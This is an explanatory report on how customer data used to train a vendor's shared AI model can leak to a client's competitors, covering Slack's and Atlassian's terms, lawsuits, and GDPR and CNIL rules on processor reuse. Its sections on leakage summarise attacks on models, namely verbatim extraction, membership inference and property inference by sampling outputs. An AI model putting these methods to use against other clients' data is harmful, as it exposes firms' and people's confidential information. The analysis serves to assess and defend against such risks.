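# Consent and purpose limits when customer data improves a model shared with competitors

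## How one client's data can reach a rival through a shared model

Many businesses rent software from a vendor that runs one online service for all its clients, which engineers also call tenants. The service holds accounts, sales plans and support tickets from hundreds of firms, and each firm sees only its own. Some vendors also use these records to train artificial-intelligence models. A shared model is trained on the data of several clients and then used to serve all of them. When some of those clients compete, this raises the questions of whether the client and the people who appear in its records permitted this use, and whether the vendor can stop one client's secrets from reaching another through the model.

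Suppose two wholesalers, A and B, sell drinks and dry goods to cafés and corner shops in the same region and use the same sales-forecasting service. Every evening each firm sends the vendor its orders for the day, listing the customer, product, number of cases, price, cost, and often the name and phone number of the person who placed the order. The vendor trains one model on both firms' orders, though neither firm can open the other's files. In return, each firm gets a weekly forecast for every product and district, and its staff can type questions and get written answers from an assistant that runs on the same model.

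The shared model still connects the two firms. In training, the vendor's computers process the orders and adjust the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit what customers bought. At runtime, the finished model takes an input from A or B and returns an output. Access checks can work well at this stage. For example, the vendor can make the assistant skip A's documents when it looks up documents for B's staff. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), on the security of AI coding tools, mentions one company system where such checks ended leakage between clients with little overhead. But the checks cannot remove what training has already put into weights that both clients use. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about colleagues with different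 clearances inside one company, and treats any model trained on sensitive records as a possible source of leaks.

Four things can pass from A to B in this way:

1. A's records, word for word. Someone at B asks the assistant for a typical café order and gets one of A's, with the customer's name and the price.
2. The fact that a particular record was in the training data. B holds a copy of an order from a café it would like to win, and works out from the model's reaction that the vendor trained on that order. So the café buys from A.
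3. A general fact about A, such as its margin or its busiest district. No single order contains it.
4. A better forecast for B, which A's data paid for.

The copied order, the telltale record and the fact about A's business are leaks. A shared its orders to get forecasts, not to give B any of this, and the service would work just as well for A if B never got it. The better forecast, however, is what the vendor is selling.

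### How the leaks happen

Language models memorise some of their training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to give the model the opening of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Researchers commonly use 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each part. To run this test, B's staff would type the start of an order and see what the assistant adds.

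A correct answer still doesn't prove memorisation, since the assistant may write "24 bottles" because cases of 24 are common. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a case where capable models reproduced passages from outside their training data about as often as passages from inside it, because they were copying text from the prompt. Testers can check for this by running the same test on comparable passages the model has never seen. If the assistant gives an odd negotiated price, say 17.35 a case, for A's real customer and never for invented ones, memorisation is the likely explanation. A model that returns only numbers is less able to reproduce an order than one that writes sentences, so the assistant is the more vulnerable part of this service.

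Membership inference means testing whether a given record was in a model's training data. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that strong versions of the attack can work on language models, but with limited success in practical settings. They scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so B would often be wrong about whether a single order was in the training data. B may care more about whether A uses the service at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) studies a similar attack, in which the attacker has some data from one task and tries to tell whether that task as a whole was used to train a shared model. That attacker can also read the model's internal representation of each input, which a forecasting client normally cannot.

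Property inference is the attempt to learn a general fact about a data set from a model trained on it. The method can be quite simple. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model many times for typical texts, label each text for the feature they want to know about, and count the labels. With 500 generated texts, they could estimate the share of women among the patients in a medical data set to within two percentage points on average. That model had learned to reproduce whole conversations; the same method estimated the share much less accurately on models that had learned only to answer questions. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats this as a commercial risk, because a firm that sells access to its model may reveal confidential facts about its data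 even if it never shares the data itself.

If only two clients' data trains the model, B can also estimate A's figures by subtracting its own. Suppose B works out that 60 per cent of the orders in the training data come from the north, and knows that the two firms contributed about equally. If 30 per cent of B's own orders come from the north, A's figure must be about 90 per cent, because 60 is the average of 30 and 90. With fifty clients of equal size, the same calculation gives only the average of the other forty-nine.

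Huang and colleagues concede that no useful model can keep every property of its data secret. But they point out that the sensitive properties usually have little to do with the task, so a model can answer customer-service questions without revealing how much the customers earn. This doesn't apply to sales forecasting, because where and when A's customers buy is both what A wants to hide and what the model has to learn. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that adjusts the finished model, without access to the original data, so that the share of its outputs showing a sensitive property moves towards a chosen level. That may suit a chatbot, but a sales forecaster adjusted to show a false regional mix would give wrong forecasts.

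### The better forecast

Suppose B opens a depot in a seaside town where it has never sold anything, so its own records are no help there. But A has delivered to the town for ten years, and the model has learned from A's orders that soft-drink sales double in the first hot week of the year. B therefore stocks up in time. B has learned something about seaside cafés but nothing about A as such, and next month A may gain from B's orders.

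The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), acknowledges that this kind of pooling can be beneficial. It says that firms which share data may use it to develop new products, and that pooled knowledge of consumers' risks may make insurance available to people who could not otherwise get it. Some of these benefits appear only when the pool covers a large enough part of the market.

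A can still object. If A contributes ten years of orders and B contributes two, A helps its rival more than its rival helps A. That objection is about the fairness of the deal, so the place to look for an answer is what A agreed to. The line between a better forecast and a leak is also not always sharp. If A is the only wholesaler in the seaside town, a forecast based on the town's buying pattern may also reveal A's.

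### What privacy tools and competition rules cover

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists data reconstruction, membership inference and property inference as separate privacy attacks. Huang and colleagues note that most protective work concerns individuals, which in practice means copied records and membership. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, also focuses on individuals. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, are both insignificant. A's margin is not personal data, so a model could pass this test and still reveal it.

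Competition officials consider non-public facts about a firm, such as its prices, volumes, customers or plans, competitively sensitive if a rival could use them against it. Under the European Union's test, information is sensitive if it can reduce uncertainty about the market, above all about what competitors will do next. Costs, capacity and sales forecasts can all qualify. A and B can exchange such information through a third party or a common algorithm without ever speaking to each other. Figures that can be traced to one firm are more worrying than totals, but in a market with a few stable sellers, even totals may help the sellers collude, as the subtraction above suggests.

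The main concern here is therefore facts about A's business, which a better forecast for B can reveal. For example, if A enters a June promotion in the system two months ahead and the vendor trains the model on it, B's forecast for June dips. The forecast is better because it now incorporates A's plan. Pooling can also hurt firms outside the pool if they cannot compete without the information. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* describes the difficulty for rule-makers, who may help firms collude if their rules are lenient and discourage useful collaboration if they are strict.

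### Who has to agree

A's permission is a matter of contract, and three kinds of document usually bear on it. The terms of service are the general contract between vendor and client, and they may allow the vendor to use client data to improve its products. The data-processing agreement is a narrower contract about what the vendor may do with the personal data in A's records. Product documentation is the vendor's description of how the service works, including whether training is on by default and where to switch it off. The documentation often has the details, but the vendor can usually change it more easily than a contract.

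The data-processing agreement rests on two roles from European data-protection law. *General provisions*, from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, reprints the definitions. The controller determines the purposes and means (the why and how) of handling personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A is the controller of its order book, and the vendor is its processor for as long as it works for A. It is harder to say that the vendor is working for A when it trains a model that also serves B.

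The orders also name people, such as the café owner, listed with a mobile number, and the sales staff at A. They have signed nothing with the vendor, so their protection comes from data-protection law. Under that law, consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement from the person concerned, so A cannot give it for them. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data in the EU, and France's regulator, the CNIL, writes in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) that developers of AI systems will most often use another, "legitimate interests". This ground lets a firm use the data without asking if its aim is lawful, it needs the data to reach that aim, and the effect on people is not out of proportion.

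People's reasonable expectations count in that balance. The CNIL considers whether a person's data improves only the service that person receives or the company's product in general. It says an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on its users' conversations must ask their permission. Purpose limitation also bars a company from using data collected for one purpose for another that is incompatible with it. The café owner gave A a phone number so that the driver could ring about a delivery.

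Either side can therefore agree without the other. A's managing director may accept terms that allow training without the café owners knowing, or every café owner may tick a consent box when A never agreed to help B. De-identification, the removal of details that point to a person, protects the café owners more than it protects A. Once the vendor removes names and phone numbers, the café owners have much less to object to, but the remaining prices, volumes and districts still describe A.

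Competition law also limits what A can usefully agree to. According to the European Union, a firm that gives sensitive information to a go-between may itself be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that its rivals would receive it and accepted that risk. The firm is not liable if the go-between passes the information on without telling it and it could not have foreseen this. A plain and prominent clause about sharing, which a privacy lawyer would want, might therefore count against A by showing that it could have foreseen the sharing.

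### Three technical measures

Vendors that want to use client data without these leaks have three main measures. In federated learning, each client keeps its data and sends the vendor only model updates, which the vendor combines, so A's orders should never leave A. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data (an order, a person or a whole company) can change what a computation reveals, so B should be able to learn very little from the model about any one unit. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the vendor trains for one client on top of an unchanged base model, so whatever the vendor learns from A's orders should serve only A.

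*SerenAI* (2026), a design for an AI system that handles customer documents, recommends an isolated adapter for any tuning on one customer's data, along with a list of the data used and a test for memorised text. It also requires that the contract allow the tuning, even when the adapter is isolated. Isolation takes extra computing and prevents B from benefiting from A's orders, so B loses the better forecast.

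## Slack and Atlassian: vendor terms that put customer data into models for everyone

Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, and Atlassian, which makes software for planning and documenting work, both train shared models on their clients' data. Both get permission through standard terms that clients accept without negotiation. Many of Slack's clients noticed these terms only in May 2024, and protested. Atlassian announced the change to its terms four months before it took effect on 17 August 2026.

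### What Slack's models learn from

Each organisation on Slack has its own workspace, where staff write to each other in channels, usually one for each team or topic. Slack trains what it calls "global models" on data from many workspaces. These models suggest channels to join and emoji reactions, rank search results and complete names as people type. They do not write text.

In a post published during the protest, Slack said that it had used such techniques since 2017 and that the models never read messages or files directly. They use numbers that Slack derives from activity in the workspace. For example, the time of the last message in a channel helps determine whether Slack suggests archiving it, and the number of exchanges between two colleagues affects whether Slack suggests one of them when the other starts a new conversation.

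Slack also wrote in its *Privacy Principles*, the web page explaining these practices, that its systems analyse messages and files to develop the models. Both statements can be true, though they sound contradictory. To judge whether channels cover similar topics, Slack uses an outside model that it has not trained on clients' messages, and the global model receives only the resulting score.

Suppose two rival wholesalers, A and B, both use Slack. Under this design, B can extract very little of A's data. A global model can't reproduce A's messages for B's staff, and the phrases it suggests as they type come from B's own workspace. B would also learn little about A's business from the order in which emoji appear. B does get a slightly better product, because A's clicks helped train the search ranking.

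Some of a customer's habits do affect the shared model's weights. Slack told clients that if they opted out, its global models would probably work slightly worse for them, because Slack would no longer optimise the models for any distinct patterns in their usage. So Slack does optimise for those patterns until a client opts out. This hardly matters for a model that ranks channels, but a model trained on more revealing data would also learn from each customer's distinct patterns.

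### The protest of May 2024

The protest was mostly about consent. Clients noticed that Slack trained the global models on their data by default and that opting out required an email. A workspace owner had to send it to Slack's customer team with the workspace's address and a prescribed subject line. heise online's *AI training with messages* pointed out that employees could not opt out for themselves. Security chiefs interviewed for SecurityWeek's *User Outcry as Slack Scrapes Customer Data for AI Model Training* were not surprised by the training, but they objected that clients had to do the work of opting out.

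The Stack's *Slack is scraping your messages and files to train AI by default* found identical wording in archived copies of the page dating back to October 2023. The news site, itself a Slack client, did not recall any clear notice. It cited the UK privacy regulator's guidance that consent needs a positive opt-in. That guidance would matter to the employees who wrote the messages if Slack or their employer relied on their consent, but the company that pays for Slack can accept a default setting by contract.

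Slack has a fair defence. TidBITS's *Slack AI Privacy Principles Generate Confusion and Consternation* found a version of the page from October 2020 that had roughly the same examples and did not mention AI. In its account, Slack wrote the page before the boom in text-generating models and never imagined that anyone would want to opt out of emoji suggestions. TidBITS thought the complaint about having to opt out by email was legitimate, but doubted that a setting would have been much easier to find.

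On 18 May 2024, Slack rewrote the page to state that it did not develop large language models or other generative models with customer data. This addressed the fear that a chatbot might repeat one company's messages to another. Slack did not change the default or the requirement to opt out by email.

### An instruction that Slack wrote

The permission itself is in the contract. The version in force during the protest, dated 17 April (Slack, 2024), put it under the heading "Search Optimization Authorization", which was easy to miss. The Stack checked four documents that the privacy page relied on, including Slack's terms, and reported that none of them mentioned AI or machine learning.

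Under this clause Salesforce may access a client's data for four purposes, and the client "instructs" Salesforce to process the data for them:

1. to train models for services and features that the client has access to;
2. to improve those services and features;
3. to research and develop products that the client will get at no extra cost;
4. anything else that the main agreement between them provides for.

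The verb "instructs" matters because a processor may use personal data only as the controller tells it to. If Salesforce decided by itself to train a model on A's messages, it would be choosing the purpose and so acting as a controller. It would then need its own legal ground and would have to answer to the people in the messages. Under the clause, A has ordered the training, so Salesforce remains a processor, and A has to justify the training to its own staff and to anyone else whose details appear in the workspace.

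In practice, A decides very little by giving this instruction. Salesforce wrote it, and every client gives the same one. A does not choose the model, the data that goes into it or the other companies that will use it. Salesforce also keeps ownership of the "aggregated machine learning results", which is odd if it did the work on A's behalf. The clause does require the training to serve products that A can use, and A can withdraw the instruction. But B can use the same products, and nothing in the clause stops Salesforce from using what it learned from A's data to serve B. This does not settle whether European law accepts such an instruction.

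Slack (2026) has kept the clause. The terms of 27 February 2026, on its US government site, list the same four purposes under a new heading, "Slack Search, Learning and Artificial Intelligence". The clause now covers more because the product has changed. In 2024 Slack sold its generative features as an add-on, so many clients had no access to them. According to Slack's *AI Principles*, every paid plan now includes them. An instruction to train models for features that the client has access to could therefore extend to a language model that writes summaries. However, Slack promises in the current version of its *Privacy Principles* to train generative models on customer data only if the client opts in.

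Slack has also narrowed a promise on that page. In May 2024 it promised that no global model would be able to learn, memorise or reproduce any part of a client's data. The current text rules out only reproduction. The new wording is probably more accurate, since a model that learned nothing from the data would be useless, but it doesn't cover general facts about a client that a model may pick up. Slack says on its AI Principles page that nobody can link a model's outputs to a specific client's data. That would cover such facts too, but Slack describes no test that a client could check.

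According to Slack's help centre, most of Slack's predictive models are global and learn from aggregate data from several clients, but Slack uses no "Customer Data" to train them. That term covers messages and files but not records of how people use the product. Yet the Privacy Principles still let clients exclude their Customer Data from the global models. These statements are consistent only if Slack does less than its contract allows, and a vendor can start doing more without asking clients again.

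Customers still have to send an email to opt out. Martisiute (2026), in *Slack AI Training Opt-Out Guide*, reported in September that this took under two minutes, though only an owner or administrator could send the email. Slack does not promise to retrain models that have already learned from the data. It can also change the terms after reasonable notice, and a customer that keeps using the service accepts the new ones.

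### What Atlassian changed

Atlassian's main products are Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Jira Service Management handles help desk requests, and an AI assistant called Rovo works across all three. Atlassian has more than 300,000 client organisations. The data they store is often more revealing than emoji habits, because a Jira project can show what a company is building, when it should be ready and what has gone wrong.

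Until August 2026, Atlassian used this data to improve the service only for the client it came from. In its AI Terms of October 2025, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use what clients' staff typed into its AI features, or the answers they got, to train or improve those features across clients. Under the new policy, it uses both, in the form of common phrases and topics from conversations with Rovo.

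The policy covers two types of data. In-app data is what people write, such as the text of Confluence pages and the titles, descriptions and comments of Jira tasks. Metadata is what Atlassian derives from that content and from the way people use the products. Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* divides metadata into two kinds:

- **Content attributes** are statistical characteristics, numeric fields and other derivatives of in-app data. They include the complexity of a page, a label such as "sales work item", the end date of a sprint, the response time a help desk has promised, and the story points on a task. A sprint is a fixed period of work, often two weeks. Story points are a team's own estimate of how much effort a task needs.
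- **Common patterns** are words, topics and settings that many clients share, such as the search "vacation policy" or a custom task type called "iOS bug". They come from searches, from conversations with Rovo and from the way clients configure the products. Atlassian leaves out rare items that may be unique to one organisation.

The client's plan determines the default, as Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* set out, and also how much the client can refuse:

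| Highest plan | Metadata by default | Can the client switch it off? | In-app data by default | Can the client change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Yes |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes |

Only an organisation's administrators can change these settings. The highest plan among an organisation's products applies to all of them, even if it is only a trial, so one Enterprise subscription gives control over metadata across every product. An organisation that drops from Enterprise to a cheaper plan loses that control and, according to Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*, gets 30 days' notice before the company starts using its metadata. Organisations can also exclude in-app data from particular products or spaces (areas for one team or project).

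Atlassian takes no data from government bodies, clients with arrangements under HIPAA (the US health-privacy law), some financial firms, or clients with certain other compliance requirements. It does take data from schools and universities, including government-run ones. The policy also excludes Data Center, the version that clients run themselves, and, for now, products such as Loom, Trello and Bitbucket.

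Atlassian put the policy into force on schedule. The version of its *Data contribution FAQs* online in early December 2026 describes the change in the past tense and lists the same products as before. Atlassian has since issued another version of its main contract, in force from 1 October, which added usage-based products. The terms tracker ConductAtlas rated that revision as minor.

### Deletion and retraining

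If a client opts out, or deletes a product or site, Atlassian promises in *Understand data contribution* to remove the in-app data from its training sets within 30 days and the content attributes within 90. It also promises to retrain any models that learned from that data, but gives no deadline. The retraining makes this a stronger promise than Slack's, because deleting a data set does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Clients below Enterprise cannot opt out of metadata, so the promise covers their metadata only if they delete a product or site.

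Atlassian may keep data it has merged across clients for up to seven years, and a client's choice of the country where its data stays does not apply to the merged data. Atlassian says this is because the merged data no longer belongs to any one client.

Atlassian says that it de-identifies and aggregates all contributed data before use. But to remove customer A's content attributes within 90 days, it must be able to tell which ones are A's. Those attributes are therefore still a record of one company, at least until Atlassian merges them with other customers' data.

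### What the amended contract protects

The main legal change is in Atlassian's data-processing addendum. The October 2025 version allowed Atlassian to process a client's data to provide and improve the products "for Customer" (Atlassian, 2025). The amended version limits that purpose to the "Customer only", but it also allows Atlassian to use "De-identified and Aggregated Data" to improve its products generally (Atlassian, 2026).

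The contract defines de-identified data as data that nobody can reasonably use to single out an individual person, infer something about them or link it to them. It has no such test for companies. Suppose someone at A writes in Confluence, "Drop the own-brand cola before the summer and use the shelf space for iced tea." The sentence contains no personal data, so it already counts as de-identified, yet it would be more useful to B than the author's name. A's only protection here is the documentation, in which Atlassian describes leaving out rare phrases and merging data across clients.

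The addendum also does not contain the words "train" or "AI". In April, Jason M_ (2026) complained on the company's forum, in *Atlassian Enables Default Customer Data Collection to Train AI*, that the addendum did not explicitly address training. The text now in force refers to improving products, and clients have to read the FAQs to learn that this includes training search models.

Atlassian handles the roles differently from Slack. Its addendum counts a client's settings as part of the client's "documented instructions", and Atlassian may process client data only on those instructions. A client that leaves a switch on has therefore instructed Atlassian to use the data, even if its administrator never opened the settings page. The addendum states that Atlassian acts as a processor when the work benefits one client. The new clause on improving products for everyone does not repeat this, although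 Atlassian calls itself a processor of client data elsewhere in the document.

The amendment also extended the addendum, which had covered only the data of the client and its users. It now also covers anyone else whose details they put into the products, such as a café owner in a help-desk ticket. Atlassian (2026), the main customer agreement, requires the client to inform these people and obtain every consent necessary for Atlassian's use of the data. A client on the Standard plan must therefore get permission for a use of metadata that it cannot switch off.

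### What a rival could learn from sprint dates

Atlassian's safeguards work best against copied records. The company removes names and email addresses, and a phrase that appears in only one company's searches never becomes a common pattern. Attackers can usually recognise a memorised passage because it is unusual, so leaving out unusual material is a sensible defence. Atlassian does not say how many clients must share a phrase before it counts as common, and the defence would work better if clients knew.

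In-app data has less protection. Atlassian describes removing rare items as a further step for common patterns, and it leaves them out of the recurring phrases it extracts from in-app data. However, it does not promise to remove them from all the page text its teams may use. In Atlassian's own worked example, the in-app data is a task titled "Fix login error on iOS after the latest mobile update", which many companies could have written. If Atlassian trained a text-generating model on page text that still contained rare items, the model might reproduce A's remark about cola, even with names removed. Clients on the Free and Standard plans contribute in-app data unless an administrator turns this off.

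B hardly needs membership inference to find out whether A's data is in the pool. If B knows that A uses Jira Cloud on any plan below Enterprise and is not in an excluded group, B can conclude that A contributes metadata. It is much harder to tell whether the pool includes a particular task or page.

General facts about a firm are the weakest point, because content attributes consist of them. Atlassian says that the attributes it uses for all clients do not reveal health, location, workforce or financial data, but they can still reveal a lot else about a firm. Suppose A is building an app that cafés can use to place orders, and its developers finish about 60 story points in every sprint. If they then finish 20 in two sprints running, and the end date of the next sprint moves back twice, anyone who saw those figures would guess that the app was late. A growing share of tasks labelled "sales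 work item" could point to a sales campaign, and A's help-desk response times are part of what it offers its customers.

B would need to see the figures, and Atlassian's description gives it no direct way to do so. The examples of what clients will see are better search results, templates and suggested next steps, not tables of averages. Averaging over many clients also protects A. If A's output falls by 40 points, an average over 300,000 clients moves by about one ten-thousandth of a point. Among four similar firms, the same fall would move the average by 10 points, and B could subtract its own figure. Atlassian says it wants to improve the service for "teams like yours", so the protection depends heavily on how many clients it counts as alike, which it hasn't said.

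Atlassian wants to improve its product by building templates based on the teams that use them most and learning which sequences of AI steps complete a job successfully. These improvements can come close to leaking customer information. If customer A has spent two years finding a good way to handle delivery complaints, its competitor B may get it as a suggested workflow. A would lose a small advantage even though none of its records had been copied and B didn't know where the idea came from. Suggestions about the cause of a fault would also reveal a problem at A if no other client had ever had it.

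Kondjo (2026) asked on Atlassian's forum whether information derived from the metadata of Nium, a client company, could end up in models or features for other clients. A volunteer replied that the policy allowed Atlassian to train on the data after removing personal identifiers, and referred Kondjo to customer support for a definitive answer. In substance the answer is yes, because the policy's stated purpose is to improve the products for all clients.

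### Did the clients agree?

Atlassian gave clients much better notice than Slack had. It introduced the settings between 16 April and 19 May 2026, then gave clients 90 days to review them before it used any data. It also emailed administrators and provided a webinar and a checklist for internal discussion. Some administrators struggled at first, including a user on Atlassian Community, the company's forum, who could not find the settings on a free plan.

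Atlassian argues that richer and more varied data lets it build better AI features for everyone, and that it has paired the change with new controls and stronger safeguards. Every client can refuse to contribute in-app data. According to the FAQs, clients on the three cheaper plans cannot refuse to contribute metadata, but Atlassian de-identifies and aggregates it. That is a reasonable answer to an employee's worry about privacy, but it doesn't address a company's worry about its competitors.

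Tying control over metadata to the subscription tier is harder to defend. Carey (2026), in *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier*, called the policy a significant shift in the company's positioning. A Premium client asked on Atlassian Community (2026) whether Enterprise was the only standard plan with this control, and it is. There may be commercial reasons for this, as big companies negotiate harder and their lawyers ask more questions, but a small firm's sprint dates are as sensitive as a big firm's and may be easier to pick out in a small market. Any Enterprise client can withhold its metadata, so the service evidently does not depend on having everyone's.

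A client that dislikes the terms can end its subscription at any time under the customer agreement, but it generally gets no refund and must immediately pay any fees still owed for the current term. It would also have to move years of tasks and documents to another system. The client cannot negotiate the addendum either, because Atlassian says that it cannot work from a client's own version. A client that stays has agreed contractually, but that is weak evidence that it wanted its data used this way.

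Another problem is that one administrator, often in the IT department, decides for every employee who writes a comment and every customer who sends a help desk ticket. That person may know nothing about data-protection law or which company projects are secret. Slack workspace owners are in the same position, although they can at least keep their workspace's data out of the global models with one email, whatever they pay.

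### Lawsuits over training by default

Customers have begun to challenge such defaults in court. In November 2025 a user of the design software Figma filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. The complaint alleges that Figma opted users in automatically and trained generative AI on their designs without proper permission. Figma's defaults, introduced in 2024, resembled Atlassian's. They turned training on for the two cheaper plans and off for the two more expensive ones, although customers on any plan could change the setting. Figma denies the allegations. It says that it does not train on customer data without explicit authorisation, and that it removes identifying details and looks for general patterns rather than anyone's particular designs. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether leaving a default switched on counts as authorisation.

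It can also be hard to prove that training took place, because outsiders can read a vendor's terms and settings but cannot see what went into a model. In January 2025 a paying LinkedIn user sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed private messages for AI training. The plaintiff dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn produced evidence that it had not used the messages that way.

A case against Google shows a way around this difficulty. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's call-centre software had listened in. Google replied that it was only providing a tool to those companies. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed under the state's wiretapping law because Google was allegedly able to use the calls to train its models. At that early stage the callers did not have to show that Google had used them that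 way. They were customers of Google's clients and had never agreed to any terms with Google about the calls.

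## European data-protection law: when a processor wants client data for its own model

The café owners in wholesaler A's order book have no contract with A's software vendor, just as the people who phoned Verizon and Hulu had none with Google. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, protects people without such a contract by limiting what any company may do with their names and phone numbers, even a company they have never heard of. A is the controller of its order book and the vendor is its processor, but the vendor's role changes once it wants to use the orders for its own model.

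### What the GDPR requires

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The company may use the data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Statistics and scientific research count as compatible if the company takes suitable precautions. The GDPR's preamble limits statistics to work whose results are aggregate figures that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person, so training a model that helps B's salespeople choose which café owner to visit does not count as statistics.

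Article 6(4) contains the test of compatibility. The test is unnecessary if the people concerned consent to the new use or a specific law provides for it. Otherwise the controller has to consider at least five things:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it includes sensitive kinds such as health data;
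4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

There is no pass mark, so two careful lawyers can reach different answers.

Under Article 28(3)(a) of the GDPR, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires it to do something else. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. The EDPB (2022) adds in its guidelines on controllers and processors that regulators can also penalise the processor for going beyond its instructions.

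### The CNIL's conditions for reuse

The GDPR does not spell out how a processor can lawfully get a client's data for its own purposes. The French regulator, the CNIL, explained how in guidance issued in January 2022. According to *France Issues Processor Guidelines on Reusing Personal Data*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the guidance covers processors that want to improve their products or develop new ones.

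Before the client, A, agrees, it must apply the compatibility test to the specific reuse the vendor proposes. A must refuse if the reuse fails the test and can still refuse if it passes, because the controller is free to agree but not obliged to, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. A must give any permission in writing, which can be electronic.

The café owners must also be told about the reuse. According to Lewis Silkin's *CNIL Opines on Processors’ Ability to Reuse Personal Data*, the CNIL in principle gives this job to the original controller, here A, which has their contact details. Dechert's *French DPA Sets Conditions for Processors' Reuse of Personal Data* recommends that the contract say who will inform them, and notes that A will have to update its privacy policy.

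With A's permission, the vendor becomes a controller for the reuse. As a controller, it must have a legal ground and a defined purpose, use only the data it needs, keep that data no longer than necessary, and respond to café owners who want to see their data or have it erased. A vendor that ignores the conditions risks a fine and may have to stop using the data.

Cooley rightly calls the conditions particularly burdensome for the original controller. A has to do legal work so that the vendor can improve a product that also benefits A's rival. Many clients will be tempted to skip the work or sign whatever assessment the vendor sends them.

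The CNIL gives the example of a cloud provider that wants to improve its services, which could pass the test with suitable safeguards. Baker McKenzie's *French Data Protection Authority Issues Guidance on the Reuse of Personal Data* mentions anonymisation as one such safeguard, where the provider does not need to know who the people are. The CNIL's other example would most likely fail. The law firm Pinsent Masons translates it as reuse for "commercial prospecting purposes", meaning marketing, while DAC Beachcroft describes it as reuse for commercial gain or marketing. DAC Beachcroft's wider wording would rule out almost all vendors, because they train models to make money. Pinsent Masons' narrower wording is more plausible, since the cloud provider in the first example also improves its services for commercial gain.

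This is one regulator's reading of the law, and a court could disagree. But the CNIL has applied the same logic to AI. In its advice for developers, it requires a company to do a compatibility test before building a training set from data it collected while providing a service. The CNIL's *Projet de référentiel certification des sous-traitants* (2024), a draft certification standard for processors, has one criterion for how a processor records its clients' instructions and another for what the processor does as a controller.

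### Why a blanket clause falls short

Many vendors rely on a sentence in their terms such as "we may use customer data to improve our services". According to Hunton's *CNIL Published Guidelines on Re-Use of Personal Data by Data Processors*, the CNIL does not accept a general permission given in advance, because the controller has to apply the test case by case, considering all the circumstances. A cannot tell from such a sentence which data the vendor will use, what it will build or who will get it. The sentence may even cover products nobody has thought of yet. A therefore can't weigh the consequences for café owners or tell them about the use.

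Slack's terms avoid asking for permission by having the client "instruct" the vendor to train. Under the GDPR, the roles of controller and processor depend on who actually decides why and how to use the data, so that wording does not settle the matter. The EDPB accepts that a processor may write the contract and offer a standard service if the client makes the final decision to approve how the processor will use the data. A client makes that decision when it can read a specific description of the use and refuse it, but it decides much less if the description is vague and the training comes with the product.

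A better clause would name the order fields, the model and the kinds of client that will use the model. Dechert suggests also recording the result of the compatibility test in the contract. The vendor would then have to ask the client again before using the order data for another purpose, which would be inconvenient if it releases new features every month.

### The wholesalers' orders under the test

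Suppose the vendor asks A for three years of orders, with contact names and phone numbers, to train the forecasting model that serves all its clients, including B.

A collected the contact details so that it could take orders, deliver them and send invoices. Forecasting A's own sales is close to that purpose, because A has to know how much cola to stock to deliver orders. Forecasting B's sales does not help A deliver orders. The vendor can correctly answer that A's forecasts come from the same model, but A could also get forecasts from a model that B does not use.

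The context also counts against the vendor. The café owner has dealt with A for years but has no relationship with the vendor.

Most of the data is business contacts and lemonade orders, which are harmless. The notes that A's staff attach to orders are a bigger problem. "Closed until May, owner having an operation" is health data, for which the GDPR has much stricter rules. If the café's owner is a sole trader, its orders also reveal something about the owner's income.

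The consequences depend on what the model can reveal. If B's staff could get names and phone numbers out of it, they might start calling A's customers. If it revealed that a café's orders had halved, other suppliers might ask the owner for payment in advance. A weekly forecast for a whole district would rarely cause either problem, but it could if the district has only one café.

The vendor can offer safeguards, and the obvious one is to leave out names and identifying numbers. A forecasting model needs the date, the product, the number of cases, and perhaps the type of customer and the district, but not the café owner's name.

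If the data includes the contact details and notes, the request should fail, and A would have to refuse it. If the data includes only those few fields, the request resembles the CNIL's cloud example and has a good chance of passing, though a strict regulator could still object that B's forecasts have little to do with A's deliveries. The assistant that answers staff's questions in writing is a harder case, because the vendor would first have to clean the text of the orders and then test what the model had memorised.

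### Is improving the service part of providing it?

The vendor's best argument is that it has no new purpose. A pays for accurate forecasts, and the accuracy comes from training. A model trained only on A's orders would be worse for A, for instance in a district where A has just started to deliver. When the vendor studies a crash in A's account and fixes the fault for every client, nobody says it has become a controller. The EDPB also lets processors choose many technical details of their work. On this view, pooling the clients' orders is one of those details, and A asked for it by buying the service.

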